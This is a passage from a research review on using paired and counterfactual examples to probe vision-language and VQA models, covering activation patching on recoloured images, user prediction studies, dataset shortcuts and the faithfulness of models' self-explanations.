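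These patches change a right answer into a wrong one. After the patch, the model has the vectors of a banana that really is yellow, so it should answer "yellow" if it relies on the image. The experiment therefore confirms that the colour information in the image tokens controls the answer when a model gets the blue banana right. It doesn't recreate the failure, in which a model has the vectors for a blue banana and answers "yellow" anyway. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also note that no patch changed an answer from "yellow" to "blue", but there is no reason for a yellow banana's vectors to produce "blue".

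In a more practical experiment, the researchers tried to correct the failures. They took the average difference between the vectors for altered and ordinary images and added a multiple of it to the model's internal activity as it answered. This method and a more selective version raised accuracy by up to 3.8 points on new recoloured images. The method worked best in early layers and did almost nothing for InternVL2-8B at the layer where "blue" usually overtook "yellow". All the test images had unusual colours, so some of the gain could come from a general push away from familiar colours, which would lower accuracy on ordinary photographs.

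### "Bigger" and "smaller"

Besides colour, the researchers in the same study tested size, using 727 images altered to reverse the usual size relation between two objects. They asked which object was bigger, then which was smaller. The results for the two questions agreed in only 48–54% of cases.

How to interpret this figure depends on what counts as agreement. If agreement means choosing the same object, a model that compares sizes correctly should score close to 0%, and one that ignores the edited word should score 100%. If it means answering in line with the image both times, these scores are reversed. A result near 50% is far from both. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues interpret it as a sign of keyword matching, but the word may simply have had an effect unrelated to the objects' sizes. They treat their other results on size with caution for this reason.

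Rewording the colour question had far less effect. Across eight versions, such as "Identify the color of the banana", three models favoured the same colour as in the original version about 94% of the time.

### One blue strawberry, two questions

Lietzow and colleagues used images from the same collection but changed the question. For a picture of a blue strawberry, a model had to say either what colour the strawberry was "here" (blue) or what colour a strawberry is "usually" (red). The five models, with 3 to 10 billion parameters, did well on the first question but scored 17.7–55.7% on the second, mostly because they reported the colour in the image. This error is the opposite of calling a blue banana yellow, and it suggests that for colours, an image often overrides general knowledge even when it shouldn't.

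For patching, the researchers kept only the images for which a model answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 of 467. They copied only the last token's vector, layer by layer and in both directions. Copying from the "here" run into the "usually" run first changed at least half of the answers at layer 12 in LLaVA-NeXT and layer 18 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Copying in the other direction did not do so until layers 31 and 21, respectively. The first direction took effect earlier in all five models, so the researchers suggested that the visible colour is the default and that the usual colour has to override it later.

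They then looked for the attention heads responsible. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of heads stood out, and most of these helped move the answer towards that of the run their activity came from. Disabling the helpful heads changed 68–96% of the "usually" answers to the visible colour, but only 0.8–7.5% of the "here" answers to the usual one. On a second set of images, with conflicts such as a snowplough clearing sand, the difference was smaller but in the same direction.

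Some of the heads shift their attention from the image to the text when the question is about the usual colour. In PaliGemma, however, the important heads attend to the image about equally for both questions but pick up different information. Subtracting one attention map from another, as in relative attention or VisQA, would show almost no difference for these heads.

The main objection is that the researchers found the heads by comparing two questions about one image, which favours heads that respond to the difference between "here" and "usually". Heads that carry information about the strawberry's colour do the same thing in both runs, so the search might miss them. As a check, the researchers repeated the search with one question and two images. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed after they disabled the helpful heads from each search.

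| Model | Heads found with question pairs: "usually" answers | "Here" answers | Heads found with image pairs: "usually" answers | "Here" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
| PaliGemma-10B | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 |

Lietzow and colleagues rightly emphasise that no figure in the last column comes close to the 68–96% in the first, so answers based on the image are harder to disrupt. But the pattern reverses in three of the five models, where disabling the heads from the second search affects the "here" answers more. The researchers' choice of pair therefore partly determines which answers seem to depend on a few heads. They propose crossing both questions with both images in future work, much as NaturalBench does for answers.

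### What copying a whole sequence can locate

Copying the last token's vector changed most answers in the study by Lietzow and colleagues, who tried every layer and found large effects late in the network. It changed almost nothing in the study by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, who tried one layer per model, usually around the middle. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference. In the final layer, the model computes its answer from the last token alone, so copying that vector must reproduce the answer of the run it came from.

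Copying all tokens has a similar problem at every layer. Let h₁, …, hₙ be the vectors of all n tokens at some layer, and let G stand for the rest of the network. The first word of the answer is then

answer = G(h₁, …, hₙ).

If a researcher replaces every h with its value from the yellow banana's run, G receives the same input as in that run and must give the same answer. This holds at any layer, as long as the later layers get no other input from the image. A change from "blue" to "yellow" therefore only confirms that the model answers differently for the two pictures, which the ordinary runs already showed, and is not evidence that the chosen layer is special.

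This also offers a simple explanation for the 16–40% of cases that didn't change from "blue" to "yellow". Nooralahzadeh and colleagues note that the model had sometimes said "yellow" from the start, and sometimes switched to a third word. They suggest that there may be some redundancy across layers, but a complete replacement leaves no vectors from the blue banana for the later layers to use. The model would switch to a third word whenever it had given that word for the ordinary picture.

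Copying only the image tokens is more informative. Doing this before the first layer has the full effect, because it amounts to swapping the pictures, but doing it after the final layer has no effect, because the answer depends only on the last token. The information moves out of the image tokens somewhere in between, and copying them at each layer in turn would show where.

Seen this way, the two exceptions in the table of patching results may have little to do with the type of model. Copying the image tokens had only 70% of the full effect in Qwen2-VL-7B and 81% in InternVL2-8B. Of the nine patched models, these two were also the ones in which "blue" overtook "yellow" latest, at 71% and 66% of the way through the network. The researchers used that point to choose which layer to patch, so they probably patched these models later than the others, after some of the information had already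 moved to other tokens. In the larger versions, "blue" overtook "yellow" earlier, and copying the image tokens had the full effect. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to size, but it could also come from the choice of layer.

The rewording experiment may be better evidence for an arbitration failure than the patching is. On average, the three models favoured the same colour across all eight versions of the question for 81.7% of images. For the other 18.3%, at least one version changed whether the model favoured the colour in the image or the object's usual colour. If the image came before the question, as it normally does in these models, the image tokens had identical vectors under every wording, so the way a model encoded a banana can't explain why it favoured "blue" under one wording and "yellow" under another.

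## Whether paired examples help people predict a model

Paired examples may also help people who have no access to a model's internal activity. Someone who sees a model answer "red" for both the cup and the blue plate might conclude that it ignores the object named in the question. If this conclusion is right, it should help the person predict the model's answers to new questions, and researchers can measure whether it does.

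Asking people whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for testing how well they can predict the model. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), people rated explanations of a VQA model and then predicted its answers. Higher ratings were associated with better predictions when the model was right, but with worse predictions when it was wrong.

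### Learning a model's habits

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people could predict Hierarchical Co-attention, one of the classifiers from the VQA v2 experiments. Each of 280 online workers got a single question, such as "What room is this?", with 100 images. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. During the first 50 images, some workers found out after each prediction what the model had done. The researchers then scored everyone on the other 50.

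Feedback raised workers' accuracy at predicting whether the model would answer correctly from 62.7% to about 75.8%, and their accuracy at predicting its exact answer from 21.3% to 51.1%. Workers had partly learned which answers the model tended to give, such as "no" to "Is it raining?". But always predicting the model's most common answer to each question would have scored only 31.4%, so they must also have learned something about how its answers varied with the image. Attention maps and displays of the model's confidence made no statistically significant difference.

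The images in this study differed in many ways at once. Closely matched pairs might teach people more, or teach them faster.

### Counterexamples

Goyal and colleagues, who built VQA v2, wanted a model to provide such pairs itself. After answering "red" to "What color is the fire-hydrant?", it would add "unlike this" and show what they call a counterexample, a similar photograph with a hydrant of another colour.

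Their network has one output that answers the question and another that gives a score S to each of the 24 images most similar to the original. It learns from the images that workers picked when they built VQA v2. If a worker picked I′, the network pays a penalty for every other candidate Iᵢ of

max(0, M − (S(I′) − S(Iᵢ))),

which is zero once I′ leads by the margin M. After training, the worker's choice was among the network's top five for 43.39% of questions. A random order would achieve 20.79%, and ranking the images by their similarity to the original achieved 42.84%, so the training added almost nothing.

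The method also has a flaw for anyone who wants to predict the model, because the network learns which images have a different *correct* answer and nothing checks whether its own answer would change. It could present a yellow hydrant as a counterexample to "red" and still answer "red" when asked about it. Such cases could be common, since Hierarchical Co-attention gave the same answer to both images in about half of the VQA v2 pairs even after training on balanced data. Goyal and colleagues hoped that counterexamples would build trust, but did not test them on users.

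Grand, Szanto and colleagues (2018), in *On the Flip Side*, found that a trained VQA model's knowledge contributed little to picking counterexamples. Their network received descriptions of the images, the question and the answer, plus a separate VQA model's output and its combined image-question vectors. It ranked the worker's choice in its top five 54.87% of the time. With an untrained VQA model, the score fell only to 52.48%. Replacing the combined vectors with random noise and retraining the network didn't change the score.

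The researchers suggest that VQA models may not learn to distinguish similar images, but another of their results is evidence against this. When they replaced the image descriptions with noise, leaving only the VQA model's output to tell the candidates apart, the network still scored 43.05%, about twice the chance level. The VQA model therefore provided relevant information, although most of it was also available directly from the images. The VQA model was also weak, with 47.7% accuracy, and the researchers counted only the worker's choice as correct, even when several of the 24 images would have been valid counterexamples.

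### Testing edited images on people

Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*, tested whether paired examples improve people's predictions. For each of 20 questions, each online worker saw a photograph and the model's answer, then predicted how the model would handle the same question with another image. Some groups also saw two more examples of the model's answers before predicting.

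To make these examples, the researchers erased a region covering 10–20% of the photograph and filled it in, much as Agarwal and colleagues had done. They chose regions of high and low importance, using maps of the areas people attend to when answering the question.

In the first task, workers predicted whether erasing a certain region would change the model's answer. One group had already seen the model's answers with two other regions erased, while the other had seen only the original. The normalised scores average accuracy over the two possible outcomes, so a worker who always makes the same prediction gets 50%.

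| Region erased in the test image | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Least attended | 54.23 | 62.52 |
| In between | 56.29 | 66.38 |
| Most attended | 62.91 | 66.01 |
| All | 61.30 | 66.98 |

The overall score with examples is higher than any of the three scores it combines. This is possible because the combined test also rewards workers for knowing that some kinds of region matter more than others.

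The examples helped, but the comparison group saw none, so this task can't show whether matched examples are better than others. Workers may also have learned only how stable the model's answer was for that photograph. If losing the most important region didn't change the answer, losing any other region probably wouldn't either.

The second task was harder and closer to ordinary use. Workers predicted whether the model would answer the same question *correctly* for a different, unedited photograph. This time, one comparison group saw two random examples, each with its own image and question. The table gives workers' accuracy in percent, and its last column is the average of the other two.

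| Examples shown | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.42 | 45.60 | 58.01 |
| Random images and questions | 78.26 | 46.30 | 62.28 |
| Regions erased according to human attention | 73.14 | 54.48 | 63.81 |
| Regions erased according to the model's attention | 77.16 | 42.81 | 59.98 |
| Real photographs with a different answer | 85.88 | 43.84 | 64.86 |

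Random examples improved the score by 4.3 points. Real photographs with a different answer added only 2.6 points to that, and edits guided by human attention added 1.5, so most of the benefit came from seeing any examples at all.

Even these small gains are uncertain. If all the predictions were independent, the margin of error would be about 2.2 points for the gain from real photographs and 1.7 for the gain from human-guided edits. The true margins are probably wider, because each worker made 20 predictions. The model was also wrong in 36% of the test cases for the group that saw real photographs, compared with 46–48% for the other groups, so some of that group's lead could come from easier cases.

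The random examples also came with different questions. A worker who sees the model miscount oranges twice learns that it counts oranges badly, whether or not the pictures are closely matched. The study had no group that saw random images with the same question, so its results don't show whether matching the images mattered.

Real photographs had a higher normalised score than human-guided edits, but the edits were the most useful examples for deciding when to distrust a model. Only workers who saw the edits recognised more than half of the model's errors. Workers who saw real photographs did best when the model was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than workers who saw random examples or none. They seem to have become more confident in the model generally.

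Edits guided by the model's own attention scored 2.3 points below random examples, which is disappointing because they were the only edits that needed no human labels. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) found in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* that attention maps often mislead users by highlighting a relevant region when the model's answer is wrong. A similar problem may help explain the low score. If erasing the region a model attends to changes its answer, the model may appear to be using the right evidence, and workers may then expect it to be right. Consistent with this, the group that saw these edits recognised the fewest errors.

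### Searching for the contrast automatically

People can learn only from the pairs they see, so several researchers have tried to find informative pairs automatically. An early proposal, *Question-Conditioned Counterfactual Image Generation for VQA* (Pan and Goyal, 2019), aimed to generate a realistic image that differs as little as possible from the original but changes the model's answer.

Stoikou, Lymperaiou and Stamou (2023), in *Knowledge-Based Counterfactual Queries for Visual Question Answering*, edited the question instead. Their program replaces words using WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, and a ranking of colours by similarity. It can turn "dog" into the broader "canine", the narrower "labrador" or the related "wolf". The researchers derived general rules from the results for ViLT, a 2021 VQA model. ViLT tended to keep its answer when a very different colour replaced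 "silver" or "gray", but to change it when the original colour was "red" or "green". For example, it answered "posts" when asked what surrounded a silver fire hydrant, and gave the same answer when the question said "black" or "navy".

A user would need a rule like this to predict the model. However, the researchers derived the rules by examining examples and did not test them on new questions, either with people or automatically.

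Some of the edits also changed more than intended. WordNet lists "raging" as a synonym of "hot", so "Is this a hot dog?" became "Is this a raging dog?", and ViLT's answer reasonably changed from "yes" to "no". Replacing adjectives with synonyms lowered accuracy on VQA v2 from 75.1% to 56.9%, but faulty synonyms must account for some of that drop. Bitton and colleagues avoided this problem by checking each edit against a description of the image.

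Eiter, Geibinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Logic-based Approach to Contrastive Explainability for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, built a system whose explanations people can check by hand. One neural network lists the objects in a computer-drawn scene, and another turns the question into a series of steps. Explicit logical rules then work out the answer. To explain why the answer to question Q is not some alternative F, a program looks for the cheapest change to the scene:

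minimise cost(a, E) subject to answer(E, Q) = F.

Here, a is the system's description of the scene and E is an altered description. Users can set the weight of each kind of change, for example by giving moving an object a lower weight than adding one.

In one example, the question is whether the number of rubber objects to the left of the cube equals the number of metal cylinders. The scene has one metal cylinder. The cube is at horizontal position 150, and the only rubber object to its left is at 145, so the answer is "yes". Moving the cube to position 100 leaves no rubber object to its left, so the answer becomes "no".

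The researchers ran the search on 5,000 questions. Most answers changed after one or two alterations, and none needed more than five. The search took 6.4 seconds on average. The search can also locate mistakes. When the system counted no brown cubes in a scene that had one, the researchers searched for a change that would correct the answer and found the object that the network had misread.

This certainty covers only the logical rules. If someone actually moved the cube, the first network might misread the new picture, and the answer could differ from the prediction. The method also needs a system that separates perception from reasoning, and ordinary VLMs don't do this. Eiter and colleagues left user studies to future work.

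For VLMs, a program can edit the image and run the model again. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) bases each edit on the model's explanation. For example, if the explanation for the answer "doctor" is that the man has a stethoscope, an image editor replaces the stethoscope with headphones. A language model then checks whether the new answer fits the edit and whether the new explanation reflects it. The share of edits that passed both checks ranged from 43.5% for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B to 67.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

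These scores depend heavily on the language model that chooses the edits and judges the results. Using Qwen3-235B instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro for this lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 67.4% to 55.5%, a drop about as large as its lead over the next-best model. The correct answer after an edit can also be unclear. One example in the instructions replaces a firefighter's hose with a cello, but a person in full firefighting gear could still reasonably be called a firefighter.

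### Studies with current models

There appears to be no published study in which people see paired examples from a current VLM and then predict its answers. Question pairs seem untested even with older models, since Alipour and colleagues changed only the image.

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study with recent VLMs. Participants read a VLM's explanation without seeing the image, then judged whether its answer was correct. The researchers scored each explanation on how many of its visual details another model could confirm and on how well it ruled out other answers. On one of two datasets, showing participants the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points. But participants judged answers the VLM had already given, so the study doesn't show whether they could predict its behaviour on a changed input.

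Research on text-only models comes closer to that test. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people and language models to predict a model's answers to edited questions, such as "Do all birds fly?" changed to "Do some birds fly?". Seeing the model's explanation of its original answer improved predictions, by about 30 percentage points for the weaker of the language models making predictions and about 15 for the stronger one.

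*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports less encouraging results on different tasks. Five language models, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, predicted two models' behaviour no better with those models' explanations than without them. Training the two models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the new explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A paired example avoids this risk by showing what the model did, but people can still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

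## What paired comparison cannot show about a model's reasoning

Researchers, like the people in user studies, can draw the wrong conclusion from a pair. A model passes by giving two right answers, but very different procedures can produce the same two answers.

### Different rules with the same answers

An image shows a boy and a man, each with a horizontal position from 0 (the left edge) to 1 (the right edge). The questions are "Is the boy to the left of the man?" and "Is the boy to the right of the man?". Rule A compares the two positions, while Rule B checks only which half of the frame the boy is in.

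| Boy | Man | Correct answers (left, right) | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | yes, no | yes, no | yes, no |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | no, yes | no, yes | yes, no |

With the boy at 0.2 and the man at 0.8, both rules pass. With the boy at 0.3 and the man at 0.1, rule B gets both questions wrong. Its answer still changes when "right" replaces "left", so a test that only counts changed answers would pass it on both images.

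If the boy and the man were equally likely to be anywhere in the frame, Rule B would get both answers right for 75% of images, because someone in the left half is usually to the left of someone at a random position. In a dataset that always puts one person in each half, it would always be right. The best response is to write down the rival rule and look for an image on which it gives a wrong answer.

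Standard variations may not include such an image. Song and colleagues varied left–right questions by swapping either the objects' places in the scene or their roles in the question. On photographs, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 88.85% of the original questions correctly, but got both answers right in only 81.03% of pairs with swapped roles and 78.31% with swapped places. A version of rule B that checks the half containing the object named first would pass both tests whenever the objects are in opposite halves, so only images with both objects in the same half can reveal that a model uses it.

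A changed answer may also come from confusion rather than from a rule the model follows. A VLM's vision encoder attaches a code to each image patch to mark where the patch is. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) mirrored these codes from left to right and left every pixel in place. Across three models, this produced the same answer as flipping the whole image on 84.3–93.2% of left–right questions with two options. But shifting the codes by half the image's width also changed most answers, and random rearrangements changed many. Rearrangements that reversed the order of the two objects changed 18.9–31.0 percentage points more answers than those that kept it, so the order does matter, but the rest of the effect looks like disruption. When a question has only two options, a confused model that abandons its answer must give the opposite one,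 so offering more options makes confusion easier to recognise.

The half-width shift could help distinguish rule A from rule B. It gives a boy at 0.3 and a man at 0.1 the codes for 0.8 and 0.6, which keeps their order but moves both to the other half. Only rule B's answer would change.

Trained models can also rely on different features and still have similar accuracy. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes VQA models trained under a constraint that pushed them to rely on different image features. Their accuracy on GQA stayed close to that of an ordinary model, and they often gave the same answer while focusing on different regions. A researcher might be able to distinguish the models by editing those regions, but would first have to suspect that the regions mattered.

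### When either piece of evidence is enough

Suppose a model answers "skiing" whenever it detects snow or skis. If an image contains both, removing only one doesn't change the answer, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. The table shows what would happen to the answer under five kinds of dependence.

| What the model needs for "skiing" | Snow removed | Skis removed | Both removed |
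|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | changes | same | changes |
| Skis | same | changes | changes |
| Snow and skis together | changes | changes | changes |
| Either one | same | same | changes |
| Neither | same | same | same |

Only the joint edit separates the last two rows. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) sets out the logic behind this. A *sufficient reason* is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the answer whatever else changes. A contrastive explanation, in the sense used here, is a minimal set of facts whose change alters the answer. Any edit that alters the answer must therefore break every sufficient reason. If snow and skis are each sufficient, the edit has to remove both, but if the model needs them together, they form a single sufficient reason and removing either one breaks it.

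The number of possible joint edits grows quickly with the number of elements in an image. Ten elements form 45 pairs that could be removed, and 1,023 combinations of any size. Removing several elements at once also makes the image look less natural, which increases the risk that the model is reacting to traces of editing.

Redundancy of this kind is common when a model gets the same information twice. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten VLMs on mathematical problems presented both as text and as an image, where each form contained all the information needed. Either form alone led to the same answer as both together in 80.9% of cases on problems about whether a function is even or odd, and in 54.6% on problems about the maximum flow through a network. In those cases, removing one form at a time would suggest that the model used neither.

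Cui and colleagues had to account for redundancy inside the model. The language model has its own position numbers for the image tokens, and mirroring these changed at most 2.8% of the left–right answers. The researchers note that the numbers may still be useful, because the vision encoder's codes were intact and could have supplied the direction. When they removed the encoder's left–right codes, accuracy fell to near chance, so any backup from the language model's numbers must be weak.

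### Edits that nobody thought to make

Every pair tests a difference that someone chose. Gardner and colleagues, who introduced contrast sets, recommend that experts list the abilities a dataset should test and then write edits for each. The list shows which abilities the pairs cover, but a model may fail on something that isn't on it.

For several years, many tests of how well models match captions to images contained only edits that made a caption false. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, added edits that kept it true. For a picture of brown grass, CLIP gave "blue grass" a matching score of 0.240 and "brown grass" only 0.236. A version of CLIP trained to reject false captions correctly scored "brown grass" (0.152) above "blue grass" (0.143), but it scored "chestnut grass", which is also true, lower than both (0.134).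 It had apparently learned to give edited captions lower scores even when they were still true.

Adding the new captions lowered the scores of models trained this way by up to 38.7%, while people scored 99%. Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring, because a model now has to rank two true captions above the false one, and random guessing would succeed a third of the time instead of half. Stricter scoring can't explain the whole drop, because the same change lowered ordinary CLIP's score by much less, roughly 13–15%.

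Training on either kind of edit reduced the problem, but only for that kind. Training on examples in which two phrases swapped places without changing the meaning did not help with synonyms, or vice versa.

Claims about coverage are easier to defend when researchers define a class of pairs and sample from it at random. If a model passes all of 300 independent pairs, its failure rate on that class is probably below 1%, because a model that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The estimate applies only to that class. Results on photographs of two objects on a table may be weak evidence of how the model handles crowded streets, or "in front of" and "behind".

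### Shortcuts learned from pairs

Passing a paired test is weaker evidence of reasoning when the model has trained on similar pairs. LXMERT's large gain on GQA contrast sets, for instance, came from training on edits generated by the same program that produced the test. Such training may teach a model the intended skill or only patterns in how the edits are made.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, analysed when small edits remove misleading patterns and when they add new ones. Their starting point is an ideal dataset in which no single word helps predict the answer. In VQA, this would mean that yes/no questions containing "clock" have the answer "yes" exactly half the time. Now suppose that whenever people come up with a "clock" question whose answer is "no", they discard it with probability r and try again. The probability of "yes" then becomes

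P(yes | clock) = 1 / (2 − r).

If they discard half of these questions, the probability is two thirds. Collecting more data the same way doesn't help, because the imbalance stays the same and a model gets more examples to learn it from.

An editor might then change these questions slightly but keep the word "clock". If a share s of the edits changes the answer, the probability of "yes" among the edited questions is

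(1 − s) × ⅔ + s × ⅓.

When s is one half, the result is one half and the imbalance disappears. When every edit changes the answer, the result is one third, so "clock" now predicts "no" as strongly as it used to predict "yes". Gardner and colleagues therefore advise editors to change the answer about half the time, independently of which words they edit, but acknowledge that real editors can't fully achieve this independence.

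Two existing sets of edits are consistent with the analysis. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about paragraphs, 43% of the edits containing the median word changed the answer, and almost no word remained detectably linked to an answer. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the answer, and links between words and answers looked about as common as before.

Combining the originals with an equal number of answer-changing edits also restores the balance, which is how VQA v2 works. But this only helps with words the edits leave unchanged. If editors add "empty" whenever they want the answer to be "no", "empty" will predict "no" in the combined data.

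Training on one kind of edit can also cause a model to ignore other changes. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give an example in which changing "eating" to "drinking" makes a sentence about two children contradict the sentence before it. A model trained on such edits can succeed by checking only the verb, and may then miss a change from "two children" to "three children".

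They tested this with models for the sentence-pair task that Kaushik and colleagues had used. They trained each model on 1,400 examples, either ordinary ones or pairs made by one kind of edit. The table gives average percent accuracy over five runs on three kinds of edited test examples.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
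| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Short phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training on inserted words helped with other insertions, but accuracy on negation was 14 points lower than after training on ordinary examples. Training on replaced phrases, the broadest kind of edit, generalized better. When Joshi and He increased the number of kinds of edit while keeping the amount of data fixed, accuracy on a different dataset rose, which supports their advice to collect more varied edits.

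*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding edited examples to the training data helped no more than adding a similar number of unedited ones, and could make models less robust. It still recommends edited examples for testing.

A model can pick the true caption from a pair by learning how false captions tend to be written. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that false captions produced by programs were often absurd or ungrammatical, such as "The grass is eating the horse". Models that judged only grammar or plausibility, without receiving the images, beat the best CLIP models on nine of ten existing tasks. The researchers had ChatGPT write more natural false captions, then selected examples so that judging grammar or plausibility no longer revealed the answer.

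They also tested versions of CLIP trained on false captions made by the older programs. The table compares accuracy, in percent, on older-style captions and on SugarCrepe.

| | Older captions, word replaced | SugarCrepe, word replaced | Older captions, words swapped | SugarCrepe, words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary training | 77.1 | 84.8 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| CLIP, also trained on the same kind of false caption | 94.5 | 88.3 | 94.5 | 76.2 |
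| People | 95.3 | 98.7 | 100 | 99.5 |

For swapped words, training added 26 points on the older captions but only 5 on SugarCrepe, so most of the gain evidently came from recognising the style of the older programs. Training on captions with added negation raised accuracy on such captions from 61.2% to 99.5%, but a model could achieve this by rejecting any caption that contains "no" or "not".

SugarCrepe also has shortcuts. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, trained a captioning model and tested it without images. It averaged 82.4% on SugarCrepe, compared with 72.9% for a version of CLIP that received the images. When ChatGPT made a caption false by adding an object or attribute, it also made the caption longer. A language model that chose the more probable text got over 90% of these items right. On VALSE, whose builders also tried to make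 their foils sound natural, the best average score without images was 65.4%, compared with 64.0% for CLIP.

Filtering out the clues that one model can exploit leaves clues for others. The grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues used as a filter averaged 52.7% on SugarCrepe, close to chance, but a different text-only model scored 79.5%. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) describes a procedure that replaces exactly one object, attribute or relation in a caption, then keeps false captions to which a language model assigns about the same probability as the true one. These captions may still contain clues that another language model could use.

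Udandarao and colleagues recommend matching several images with several captions at once, as *MultiInpaintCOCO* does. This matching can't rule out shortcuts that combine text and image. Feng and colleagues showed that a text-only test will miss those shortcuts.

### Asking the model what it relied on

Many VLMs can explain their answers, but these explanations don't reliably show whether a model followed rule A or rule B, because it can write "the boy is to the left of the man" after following either one. Asadi and colleagues found that a model can also describe an image it never received, and Zhu and colleagues give an example of a model reaching the right answer after miscounting.

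Javadov and colleagues tested how well models' accounts of their own behaviour match what they do. Besides the two kinds of mathematical problem, they used films, whose genres the models had to name from a plot summary and a poster, and driving questions with six camera views split into two halves. Each model answered using one of the two inputs and predicted the answer it would give with both. The researchers then supplied both inputs and compared the answers. The table gives the median share of cases, in percent, across models and missing inputs.

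| Task | Answers the model predicted would change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6 | 70.1 |
| Even and odd functions | 0.0 | 7.4 |
| Maximum flow | 0.0 | 34.4 |
| Driving | 1.8 | 28.7 |

There were 80 settings, covering ten models (including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5), four tasks and two possible missing inputs. In 78 of them, the models underestimated how often their answers would change. In the other two, no answers changed.

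For the mathematical problems, predicting no change is wrong because the model reads one form less reliably than the other. The prediction is reasonable if one considers only the problems, since either form contains everything needed to solve them. The film result is partly due to strict scoring, which counted adding or dropping a single genre as a change. Under a looser rule, the median was still 62.9%.

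The wording of the request also affects the models' predictions. The prompt told models that repeating their answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed this hint for two models, the median predicted change for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across four alternative wordings, the models still underestimated the change in 52 of 64 settings.

Perhaps a model shouldn't be expected to predict evidence it hasn't received, but its output could at least flag that a poster may not be enough to determine a film's genre. When models did flag their evidence as insufficient, the film answer later changed in a median of 77.6% of cases, so the warning was informative. But it accompanied only 13.9% of the answers that changed.

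The models' accounts of answers they had already given were also unreliable. When given both the summary and the poster, the models implied in 14.3% of cases that neither input alone would have produced their answer. When the researchers tested each input separately, this was true in 38.0% of cases.

The driving task gives some support to self-explanations. People had marked which camera view contained the evidence, so the researchers could check whether the model's explanation pointed to the correct half. When an explanation singled out one half, it was correct in 97.3% of cases, compared with 86.9% when the comparison of answers singled out one half. The models could often identify the relevant evidence, but this doesn't establish that their answers depended on it. With only 55 questions, the result is also tentative.

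These main results all come from models answering without extended reasoning. Two small models gave similar results with it switched on, but the larger ones might not. For now, a written explanation is most useful as a source of predictions that researchers can test by editing the inputs.

### What a failed pair can refute

Paired comparison provides stronger evidence when a model fails than when it passes. Suppose someone claims that a model answers left–right questions by correctly comparing the two objects' positions. If the model answers that the boy is both to the left and to the right of the man, the claim is false for that image. We can conclude this without knowing how the model works internally. If the model passes, the claim may be true, but the model could also be using any other rule that gives the same answers.

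When an edit removes the snow from an image but leaves the skis, "skiing" may still be correct, and the model may have used both to reach it. When an edit changes the correct answer, redundant evidence doesn't excuse repeating the old one, which is now wrong whatever the model used to reach it. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat an unchanged answer in VisualFLIP as a failure to use the changed evidence, but they don't claim to measure the mechanism.

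The refutation holds only if the edit changes the correct answer and the model's output is not a random slip. The claim must also be specific. A model that compares positions but mistakes a coat stand for the man will fail, which refutes the claim that it compares the boy with the man but not the claim that it compares positions. One failure also doesn't show that a model never compares positions, so a general claim needs a failure rate.

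Patterns among failures can narrow the possibilities further. Cui and colleagues found that in most of the remaining errors, their models gave the same relation whichever object the question was about. A preference for "left" would produce this pattern, and so would the version of rule B that checks the first-named object, whenever both objects are in the same half. Sorting the errors by position would distinguish these explanations, because rule B would produce "left" for two objects in the left half and "right" for two in the right half. Activation patching could also test whether the second object's position affects the answer at all.

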